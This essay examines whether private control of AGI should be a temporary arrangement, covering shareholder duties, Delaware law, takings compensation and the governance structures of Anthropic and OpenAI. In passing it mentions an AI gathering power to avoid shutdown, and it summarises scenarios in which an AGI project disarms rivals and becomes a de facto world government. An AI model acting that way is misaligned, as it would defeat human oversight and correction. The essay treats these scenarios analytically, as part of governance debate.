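# Company control of AGI as a temporary arrangement: shareholder duties, democratic mandate and handover to a more legitimate body

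## The claim that company control of AGI should be temporary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any economically valuable computer-based task about as well as a person, or better. Private companies are the closest to building one, which raises the question of whether a company that succeeds should keep control of it. One answer is that it may do so temporarily, until a body with a better claim to decide for everyone takes over. Some critics think a company under ordinary law needs no successor, others think the handover would itself be dangerous, and others think nobody should build AGI at all.

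The researcher Alan Chan gave an early and clear version of the case for a handover in *Alignment is not enough*, a blog post dated 11 January 2023. He imagines that a technology company, Onus, announces an AGI tomorrow. Onus has the best guarantee anyone could get that the system will do what Onus intends, without side effects that would surprise the company. The guarantee might come from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), limits on the system's abilities, proofs or long testing. Any of these would do, because Chan uses the guarantee to set the technical problem aside and see what problems remain.

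The remaining question is whose intentions the system carries out. An AGI that reliably does what Onus wants will do so whether Onus wants to cure cancer or to make a government more compliant, and the certificate applies equally to both cases. Asked whether Onus should be the sole controller, Chan answers "very clearly no", because Onus has obligations to its shareholders, who "were not elected to represent humanity". He wants people to treat the company's control as a "transition period" before a more legitimate body takes charge.

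Chan defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task that a person can do through a computer, including scientific research. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal define it as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive function. The difference matters little to the argument about control, which depends more on the system's breadth. A system that can do research, write software and run an office gives its holder power in many fields at once. Some people who make the argument also assume that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

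Chan uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what those who control it intend. He calls this "value-free" because an engineer could achieve it without settling any questions of moral philosophy. It is not entirely value-free, since his definition also rules out behaviour that "basically nobody would want", such as gathering power to avoid being switched off, and someone has to judge what counts. He uses "strong alignment" for an AI that acts on the values people share, or on those they would come to share with better understanding. Many researchers use "alignment" to mean something closer to this, so the title of his post may sound wrong to them. It would matter less who controlled AI systems if developers knew how to make them strongly aligned and chose to, but Chan doubts that they would choose to.

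The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates the technical question from the political one in much the same way. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, while legitimacy concerns what right anyone has to set those objectives and whether the people who live under them accept that authority. His evidence is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public came to dispute a few firms' right to make the rules. Abiri, though, uses legitimacy in the sociologist's sense of a widespread belief among the governed that power is rightful, whereas Chan's complaint is about whether the power is in fact rightful. Onus might therefore be legitimate in Abiri's sense if the public liked it, at least for a time, without answering Chan's complaint.

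### The layers of control

Control of AGI is the power to decide how to train the system, when to release it, how to use it and when to shut it down. In a real company no single person has all of that power, and it helps to pull the layers apart:

- owning shares, which brings a claim on the profits;
- voting those shares;
- choosing the directors;
- deciding what to train and what to release;
- holding the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run;
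- making the law that binds everyone above.

At Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, the people who own most of the company, the people who win its general shareholder votes and the people who choose most of its directors can be different. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock in the company's filing. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. The seven founders hold the other 50.1% through one Class F share, which pays them nothing. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N shares, which carry a full economic interest and almost no votes. A single Class T share, also without economic rights, lets a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board.

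Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides by default, but a safety committee within the non-profit that controls the company can halt a release.

The two lowest entries on the list, weights and law, came into conflict in February 2026. The US Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), an essay on the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, reports that by several accounts US forces still used Claude in strikes on Iran in March, after a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply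 embedded in classified systems to remove quickly. The government's formal authority over the model did not give it the practical ability to switch it off.

A proposal for a handover therefore has to specify which layers it would transfer. A public fund could buy every share in Onus and leave the same executives deciding on releases. Onus could give a copy of the weights to an international body and keep running its own. Chan asks how, in practice, a company would transfer an AGI safely, but does not answer the question.

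### The argument step by step

Chan's reasoning comes in prose, and later writers have supplied parts that he passes over quickly. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Controlling AGI would mean making decisions that shape everyone's future.
2. Such decisions need a mandate from the people they bind.
3. A company answers to its shareholders, whom the public did not choose.

So a company should not have lasting, sole control of AGI.

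4. No body with such a mandate is ready to take control.
5. An interim holder could hand control over to one.

So people should treat company control as a transition, and should plan the successor now.

These premises are of different kinds, and different evidence bears on them. Premise 1 is a prediction about technology and power. Premise 2 is a moral claim, which no fact about AI could prove or refute. Premise 3 is mainly a legal claim about whom directors must serve, along with the fact that the public does not elect shareholders. Premise 4 is a description of present institutions and a prediction that they will not be ready in time. Premise 5 is a prediction about how people with great power will behave, but it is also partly legal, since a contract or statute might make them keep their word.

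*AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, explains how control of AGI could shape everyone's future. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what the system aims at, and so controls its behaviour and that of the systems it helps to build. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the project reaches superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. It could automate most of the economy, disarm rival powers or block other projects, and would then be acting as a world government even if nobody had planned one. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model, but that would be its own choice. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far one project can manage it without outside help. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows these quantities, and lists "not much" happening among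 the possible outcomes.

Lazar and Pascal reach a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden leap. In their account, power shifts gradually to AGI systems through many sensible decisions. If AGI is better than most people at nearly every cognitive task, it will probably be better at the tasks of governing, and schools, firms and public agencies will have good reason to hand those tasks over. In time they may let the system choose priorities as well as carry them out.

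The best reply to both accounts is that a company is subject to a state. Railways and drug companies also changed how everyone lives, and most democracies thought it enough to regulate them. Forethought itself considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the state starts with far more force, can watch what the company does and can take it over. If that remained true after AGI, a legislature could still correct the decisions that shape everyone's future, and premise 1 would describe the state better than the company. The argument works only if AGI, unlike earlier technologies, gives its holder the means to escape the law or take control of it. Someone who finds that implausible has reason to ask only for good regulation.

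Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few people at a few companies to decide, without a mandate, to pursue AGI. Even a public-spirited board of directors cannot represent all the societies that AGI would change. Asking the public for its views is not enough, because the company still sets the agenda and decides where those views count.

Taken at full strength, this argument proves more than Chan wants. If decisions about AGI need a mandate, Onus lacks one on its first day as much as in its tenth year, so the word "lasting" in the first conclusion has no obvious support. Necessity is what justifies a temporary exception, because the AGI exists, somebody has to hold it, and nobody better is available. Chan's story assumes this necessity, since it begins after Onus has built AGI. Before that point, not building it is also an option, and Lazar and Pascal insist that democratic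 publics should decide whether they want AGI at all before anyone debates who should run it.

Company heads have conceded part of premise 3. In a television interview in November 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He proposed regulation as the remedy, not that anyone take the company's place. His concession also does not address the legal half of the premise, which concerns whether directors must put shareholders first. Corporate law on that question is less simple than the phrase "shareholder obligations" suggests.

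The first conclusion rules out only company control that is both lasting and sole. It is consistent with a company continuing to operate an AGI under binding public authority.

Abiri's argument supports premise 4, that no successor is ready. He describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern how AI behaves. A team in San Francisco chose the values of Claude, which people use in dozens of countries. Each national legislature has a mandate only from its own citizens. Abiri calls Anthropic's document a "placeholder" for institutions that nobody has built yet, and he sees a risk that people will mistake it for the finished thing.

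Chan's own argument gives reason to doubt that an interim holder would give up control. He distrusts the leaders of Onus because he expects power to corrupt them, and he answers several objections on that basis. But the more power corrupts its holders, the less likely they are to give it up. He also sets no end date for his "transition period" and no rules to govern it, which leaves premise 5 the least supported of the five.

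Chan argues more fully for planning early. An international body takes years to set up, and he fears a repeat of the League of Nations. Onus will not have years once the AGI exists, because states, terrorist groups and other companies will try to steal or seize it, and a competitor might build its own within a few months.

The competitor could still be dangerous even if Onus shares its safety methods. Chan thinks a method that works only up to some threshold of ability is more plausible than one that works on a model of any ability. A rival seeking profit would then have a motive to push its model past the threshold, where the method is no longer guaranteed to work. Stopping every other project would remove that danger, but Chan would not want Onus to impose a halt by itself, since Onus would again be deciding without a mandate.

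He would be less worried if there were evidence that a single company leads by several years, or by however long it takes to create a legitimate body. Proof that strong alignment is possible and that developers want it would also reassure him. So would leading companies working in good faith with governments and civil society, for example by widening their boards or publicly committing to hand over the AGI at some point. His urgency therefore depends on guesses about timing and conduct that could prove wrong, but his objection to permanent company control does not.

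### Whether a government is a danger or a stage

Chan counts seizure by a single government among the dangers. He thinks the United States could find a national security reason to take the AGI from Onus, and that nobody could then get it back. He worries about how an army might use it, and also that force would have settled a question people should have settled together. The successor he sketches, a kind of security council for AGI, would draw its authority from states, so he does not oppose state involvement as such.

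Forethought, by contrast, sees government leadership as an improvement on private control, at least for anyone who takes the world-government scenario seriously. Corporate governance was not designed to handle political power and has not been tested at it. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AGI was running. Democratic government has a track record of handling political power and a better claim to rule. But a single government could also turn autocratic, so Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, under an explicitly interim agreement that its members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. It claims only that the scenario makes this more attractive, not that it would be best all things considered.

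On both views, sole control by one government is a serious risk and the terms should be settled in advance. Forethought expects that if a private company reaches AGI first, its government will step in anyway and hastily set up a state project without other countries.

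## What directors owe shareholders

American courts let directors put safety, staff or the public ahead of this year's profit, provided they go about it sensibly. Chan objects to Onus partly on the legal ground that the company has obligations to its shareholders and so will serve them rather than everyone. This is mostly wrong about directors' everyday decisions. The law is stricter when directors sell the company or give away what makes it valuable, and a handover of AGI would probably count as one or the other.

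### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for their own gain. Shareholders who think a director has breached either duty can vote against that director or sue, usually on the company's behalf, in which case the company collects any damages. Delaware law matters most here because Anthropic, OpenAI and most other large American companies are incorporated there.

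Judges rarely ask whether a director's decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest acted properly, and they leave the decision alone if any rational business purpose could explain it. They defer in this way because they doubt their own commercial skill and worry that directors who had to pay for every decision that turned out badly would stop taking risks.

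A board that wants to spend money on the public can nearly always defend it as good for shareholders eventually. It can argue that customers will trust the company more, regulators will leave it alone, and good engineers will stay. The court asks whether a rational director could have believed these predictions, not whether they come true.

### When the law insists on shareholder value

Critics of corporate power often cite Dodge v. Ford Motor Company, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Ford had a surplus of more than $100 million, and Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to cut the price of cars, expand the works and employ more people, and in court he talked as though the shareholders had already made enough money. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% and were building cars of their own, sued. The court held that a business corporation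 exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

Ford lost the dispute over the dividend largely because of his own testimony. If he had told the court that cheaper cars would attract more buyers and so increase profit, the court would have had little reason to interfere.

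In Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once a board has decided to sell the company, its job is to get shareholders the best price. Revlon's board was fighting off a hostile bidder and agreed to sell to a friendlier one, partly because that bidder promised to support the value of notes held by Revlon's creditors. Directors may look after creditors, employees or towns if shareholders get some related benefit, but after deciding to sell they may not accept a lower price for anyone else's sake. Later decisions limited the rule mainly to cash sales, break-ups and deals that hand control to a single owner.

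The Delaware Court of Chancery's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) concerned craigslist, a company that declined to make money. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster ran the site, which carried mostly free classified advertisements. eBay had bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, and the two men owned the rest. *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, says eBay used its board seat to get craigslist's confidential data and built a competitor with it. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three defensive measures, two of which the court cancelled. One was a rights plan, or poison pill, which dilutes the holding of anyone who buys more than a set share of the company.

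The two men said the plan would protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. The judge was not persuaded. He wrote in his opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, that the pursuit of other interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", and he found that they had hardly tried to show that it would. The Yale comment accepts the result but criticizes this part of the reasoning, since the plan would have failed on other grounds.

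The judge did not order craigslist to start charging. He applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule because directors who put up defences against a buyer may be protecting themselves. For everyday decisions, he restated the usual rule that courts will not question directors who rationally judge that a charitable gift or higher wages will eventually benefit shareholders.

The sale of Twitter shows how directors' duties to shareholders apply at a company that many people regard as part of public life. Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy it for about $44 billion, tried to back out in July, and completed the purchase in October after Twitter sued to enforce the deal. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, refusing his offer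 would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

That is slightly too strong as a general rule, because Delaware does not force a board to put a company up for sale. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, resist a cash bid for all its shares that they honestly thought was too low. But the directors in Gadinis's example cannot say the price is too low, so their only remaining reason to refuse is a preference about who should own the company, which is roughly the reason Newmark and Buckmaster had.

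### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created another option in 2013, a type of for-profit company called the public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires these companies' directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. The statute does not rank or weight the three interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

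As of August 2026, Delaware's rules on directors' duties and on lawsuits dated from 2020 amendments. They require very little of directors. A balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is "informed and disinterested" and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This rule matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

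Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only those who hold enough stock, alone or together. At an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares. At a listed one they need either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic at its $83 offer price the difference is enormous:

- 2% of 13.37 billion shares is about 267 million shares, worth $22 billion.
- $2 million buys about 24,100 shares.

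Two thousand people with $1,000 of stock each could therefore bring a case together. They would still have to overcome the weak standard of review. To sue on the company's behalf, they would also normally need to have owned the shares when the board made its decision.

The public has no such right. Under the statute, a director owes no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. The directors must consider someone who loses a job to Onus's AGI, or whose country comes to depend on it, but that person cannot sue them for failing to do so. The company must also report at least every two years on how well it has served its public purpose, but the report goes only to shareholders unless the company's own rules make it public.

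A Delaware public benefit corporation can also give up that status fairly easily. The current subchapter on these corporations doesn't require a special majority, so under Delaware's ordinary rules the board can propose a new charter and shareholders can approve it with a majority of the votes, unless the existing charter requires more.

Some scholars think the public benefit corporation is nearly redundant. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports their argument that the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider other interests. That seems right for everyday decisions, but the argument is weaker for a sale of the company. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors would have had to consider how Musk's ownership would affect users as well as the price he offered.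 They could have rejected his bid, or accepted a lower one from a buyer they trusted more, and given their real reason. Few shareholders have sued over these duties, so nobody knows how much money a Delaware judge would let a board forgo.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the legal scholars Fried and Reiter conclude that any fiduciary duties the people guarding the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic may owe investors do not prevent them from putting the mission ahead of profit. Chan's "obligations to shareholders" are thus weaker at these two companies than at most. But this freedom brings no new accountability, and Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals".

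### Pressures that do not come from the law

If the law leaves directors this much room, it can't explain why companies with public missions so often behave like any other company. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI, which has been a non-profit, a capped-profit hybrid and a public benefit corporation, and with Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that also has a trust. It concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favour of money, whatever their legal form, because AI is so expensive to build. The comparison is good evidence that legal form is not decisive, but weaker evidence that the need for capital is the cause, because the companies also compete with each other and pay their staff in shares.

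Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, most of it on computing over many years, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts the commitments due within twelve months of the end of September 2026 at about $70.7 billion. The company expects to keep roughly $117 billion from its November share sales, so it could pay those bills without asking investors for more. A cautious board should worry about the later bills, which the company can meet only from future revenue or new investment.

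Employees paid in shares can put pressure on a board faster than a shareholder lawsuit can. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with a large claim on future profits, and argues that AI companies limited the power of their shareholders but not of this group. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which no investor could dismiss, removed Altman as chief executive. Within days employees were threatening to leave together for Microsoft, and the board took him back without any shareholder having to sue. Anthropic's staff now have a market for their stock as well. Bercea reports that on its first day of trading, directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, were free to sell up to 315 million shares, so each dollar on the share price was worth up to $315 million to them.

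Of the pressures on directors, economists have modelled takeover most carefully. The Harvard chapter sets out an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A bidder offers a good price for a company that behaves well, intending to run it less scrupulously for more profit. Many shareholders would prefer the company to keep behaving well, but each holds too few shares to affect the outcome and feels no responsibility for it, so they sell and the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this lower the company's standards first, to raise the share price and deter bidders. Hart and Zingales add that boards do much the same when there is no bidder, because they wrongly believe the law requires it.

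The last of these pressures comes from rivals. Fried and Reiter expect companies without a mission guardian to rush into whatever a guarded company gives up, which would cost the guarded company money and do the public little good. Anthropic seems to agree about the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and expects to lose to competitors unless its AI systems help build their successors.

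If a legislature abolished every duty to shareholders, directors would no longer mistakenly believe that they must maximise profit, and some decisions would change. But companies would still need capital, and their staff would still have an interest in the share price. Companies where each share carries one vote would also still face the threat of takeover, unless the new law made it easier to refuse a bid. Takeover is already hardly a threat at Anthropic, because the founders hold a majority of the general vote.

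Competition would also remain, and it is the hardest of these to remove by redesigning the company. A state or a foundation could supply the capital, and Onus could pay its engineers in cash, though it would lose some talent, but nothing in its charter can slow a competitor. A public body that took over Onus would have the same problem unless it also had authority over the competitors.

### Two decisions

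Imagine Onus has a model ready for sale, but its safety team cannot rule out that criminals could use it to do great harm. The board reads the team's report, questions the people who wrote it and delays the release by a year, which costs the company $10 billion in profit.

If Onus is an ordinary Delaware corporation, a shareholder who sues over the delay will almost certainly lose. The directors informed themselves and gained nothing personally, and avoiding the lawsuits, regulation and lost customers that a disaster would bring is a sufficient reason for the delay. The result might differ if the board had never opened the report, if its members had invested in a rival that stood to benefit, or if the chairman had announced, as Ford more or less did, that the shareholders had made enough money and the delay was not their concern.

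A public benefit corporation could make the same choice more candidly, recording in its minutes that the delay protects people outside the company and that shareholders will never get the $10 billion back. A court would ask only whether the decision was informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could make. It would apply the same test to a board that read the same report and released the model the next day. This body of law allows directors of either kind of company to delay but does not require them to, so the pressures described in the previous section will probably decide whether they do.

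The second decision is to give a public body the AGI's weights, its code and the exclusive right to run it, for nothing. In an ordinary corporation this is very hard to defend. Delaware allows companies to make charitable gifts, but its courts expect them to be reasonable in size. Ortutay notes that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A gift of that size can be justified as an investment in goodwill, but a company that gives away its main asset has no business left to benefit from that goodwill. Judges call a transfer like this "waste", meaning an exchange so one-sided that no sensible business person could think the company got fair value. A majority of shareholders cannot approve waste if the rest object.

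It is uncertain whether the directors of a public benefit corporation could hand over AGI and leave shareholders with nothing. A board might reason that a privately held AGI endangers everyone, including its own shareholders, and that no smaller step would remove the danger. Some people of sound judgment would approve of that decision. But directors must balance the three interests, and this plan gives the shareholders' interest no weight. Disposing of nearly all a company's assets also normally requires a shareholder vote. At Anthropic, the founders could probably supply the majority by themselves, but the other owners would then have strong reason to sue.

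A company can avoid this difficulty in two ways. The first is to have investors agree to the terms before they invest. OpenAI's early terms capped investors' returns and reserved the benefit of licences to any AGI for its non-profit and "the rest of humanity", so people who invested on those terms would have had little to complain about. The second is to transfer less. Companies often give valuable things away for business reasons, and the judge in the craigslist case called free advertisements a sales tactic. Onus could let a public body inspect the system, keep a copy of the weights in escrow, or hold a veto over releases, and each of these is much easier to describe as good for the company than handing over the whole system.

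### What a paid transfer would cost

A sale avoids the charge of waste. Anthropic's share price gives an idea of the cost, although it reflects the company's value in November 2026, including whatever chance of AGI investors saw then.

The share count depends on what the buyer means to acquire. Bercea takes from the final prospectus a figure of 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering and the private sale that accompanied it. When the deal closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had also bought all 147 million of their optional shares, which brings the total to about 13.37 billion. Employees and others hold options and rights to further stock, and counting those gives about 18.14 billion. At the offer price:

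- 13.37 billion × $83 = about $1.11 trillion
- 18.14 billion × $83 = about $1.51 trillion

The higher figure matches the valuation Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. It is the better guide for a body that wants to acquire the whole company, because people with unvested stock would also expect payment. It is somewhat too high, though, because option holders must pay to turn their options into shares.

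The share price also changes from day to day. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a first-day close of $97.17, and Zinner gives $88.91 for the next day.

| Shares counted | At $83.00 | At $88.91 | At $97.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding, 13.37 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Including options and stock rights, 18.14 billion | $1.5 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

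Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price. Musk's offer for Twitter was 38% above the share price just before he disclosed his stake. The same premium on $1.51 trillion would bring the price to about $2.1 trillion. The new owner would receive the company's cash, which exceeded $130 billion in June 2026 before the share sale, and would take on its commitments to computing suppliers.

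A rich state could borrow that much, but an international body with no power to tax would need its members to pay. The price would probably be far higher once a company had AGI and everyone believed it did, which is a reason to agree on a price, or a formula for one, while investors still disagree about whether AGI is coming.

A public buyer that has raised enough money to make an offer might still lose to a richer private buyer. If Onus is an ordinary corporation and its board has decided to sell control for cash, Revlon requires the directors to seek the highest price. A public benefit corporation could accept the public body's lower offer and explain why. Only in this situation could the company's legal form change the outcome of a handover, and Delaware's courts have given little guidance on how large a discount they would accept.

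### When the state must pay

Governments do not have to wait for a willing seller. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the federal government to take private property for public use, but only if it pays just compensation, and the Fourteenth extends the rule to the states. (Which officials have the power to order a seizure is a separate question, which comes up again under government control.)

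The state owes compensation almost automatically when it takes the property itself. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that growers had to set aside for a federal programme, so the rule covers more than land. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Court held that a company's trade secrets were property and that the government could owe compensation for disclosing them. Model weights that a company keeps secret would very likely qualify. Taking a copy and leaving Onus the original would not free the state from having to compensate it, because much of a secret's value lies in nobody else having it.

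Compensation is based on fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. Courts measure the owner's loss, not the taker's gain, so the government would not owe Onus the value of AGI to humanity. They also disregard price changes caused by the government's own project, which stops officials from driving down the share price before they buy. Model weights have no open market, so the two sides would dispute their value for years.

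A temporary taking costs less than a permanent one, but the government must still pay compensation. The US Army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha during the Second World War. In 1949 the Supreme Court decided that the government owed rent for the building and also had to pay for the use of the business as a going concern, since the owner could not serve his customers in the meantime. A government that ran Onus for five years and then passed it to a successor would face a similar claim, and another for the final transfer.

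Courts treat regulation differently. In Penn Central v. New York City (1978), the Court let the city forbid an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owner. Judges in such cases weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The government would probably owe no compensation for a law that delayed Onus's releases, opened its systems to inspectors or gave a public authority a veto, even if shareholders lost a great deal of money.

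In the Monsanto case, the Court found that the company could expect confidentiality for pesticide data it gave the government while a statute promised this, but not for data it submitted after Congress had changed the terms. Horne limits the lesson, since the Court would not let the government make growers surrender property merely for permission to sell an ordinary product. But it distinguished raisins from pesticides partly because pesticides are dangerous, and in that respect AGI looks more like a pesticide. A legislature that set the terms of a handover before anyone had built AGI would therefore have a better chance of limiting compensation than one that waited, because investors who bought in afterwards would have known the terms.

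## Whether a company's structure can make it answer to the public

The public does not choose any of the directors of Anthropic, OpenAI or Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI comes closest to answering to voters, because the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold the charity that controls it to conditions they negotiated in 2025. Anthropic has done more than most companies to keep investors from controlling its board, but the trustees who choose most of the board answer mainly to one another. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation in which two founders hold most of the votes.

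A legislature could stop a release at any of the three. The table covers only what their own structures allow.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove directors | The trust removes three alone and a fourth with a board committee's consent; the founders' share decides the other three | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, can remove all of them | Shareholders, with two founders holding just over half the votes |
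| Who can stop a release | Management or the board; the trust only through directors | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee | Management or the board |
| Who can sue over the mission | Shareholders with enough stock | Shareholders with enough stock; two attorneys general | Nobody, though shareholders can sue over directors' ordinary duties |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

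Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no money at stake would choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Lichtenberg listed the trustees in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

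The founders helped pick the first trustees. Zinner reports that sitting trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board beforehand, but no outside body has to approve the choice.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it can choose only three of them, a minority of the board, without anyone else's approval. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust appoints and removes four directors. Ortutay counts three, plus a seventh director whom the trust nominates but can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The two counts are compatible, since Zinner, working from the final prospectus, gives the trust four seats and adds that one of them needs further approval. Anthropic itself writes only that the trust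 "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority.

The founders need to own little of the company to keep the voting power of their Class F shares. Each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, and their combined holdings make up about 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. They would then own about 2% between them and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

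The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the share's vote, so any four of them control it, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out. If they cannot form a majority, the share's vote follows the split among the public's Class A votes. A deadlock is unlikely on a yes-or-no question while all seven take part, but if one founder left, the other six could divide evenly, and public shareholders would then decide the matter.

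The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. While three remain, two of them could direct a majority of the general vote. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can also name ranked successors in confidence, so outsiders may not know who is next in line.

The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This is the closest the structure comes to a planned succession. Control would pass from seven self-appointed founders to five trustees selected by earlier trustees.

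Investors without votes may still have influence through contracts. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, both before a small dilution, and neither stake carries a vote on general matters. But Anthropic's suppliers, several of which are also shareholders, have agreements that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence of a supplier using these rights to pressure the company. The rights would matter most if Anthropic ran short of money, since it must keep paying for its computers even if the board wants to delay a model.

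### A disagreement between the trust and the founders

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to hold back a new model and the founders want to release it. The trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, so they have to work through directors.

1. The board votes. The three directors whom the trust freely chose oppose the release, and the three whom the founders chose support it, so the seventh director decides.
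2. If the seventh opposes the release, the board has voted four to three against it and can instruct the chief executive to wait. The founders can replace their own three directors, but their 50.1% does not count in the election of the other four.
3. If the seventh supports the release, it goes ahead. The trust can dismiss its own three directors and appoint three more determined ones, who would also lose by four to three. It needs the nominating committee's consent to remove the seventh.
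4. Founders who have lost on the board can try to change the rules. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders have a class of stock for this sort of purpose, Class E, which pays nothing and votes only on certain limited matters.

Under Delaware law, every director owes the same duties to the company, whoever elected her, so she cannot treat her job as voting the way the people who chose her would like. The example assumes that directors do vote that way. In practice, a director the trust picked might find the sales forecast persuasive, and one the founders picked might side with the safety team. The trust's influence therefore depends heavily on whom it appoints.

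The trust's control of the board also depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, before the listing. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust had therefore been without a majority of the directors for more than four months, even though it had the right to fill most of the seats.

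Under the rules that loops describes, Anthropic also had to tell the trust before it transferred a sufficiently capable model. If the new charter keeps that duty, the trustees would at least hear of a handover before it happened.

### OpenAI's charity and the two attorneys general

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power than Anthropic's trust has now. The board governed a charity, and a simple majority could remove the chief executive. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave little further explanation in public.

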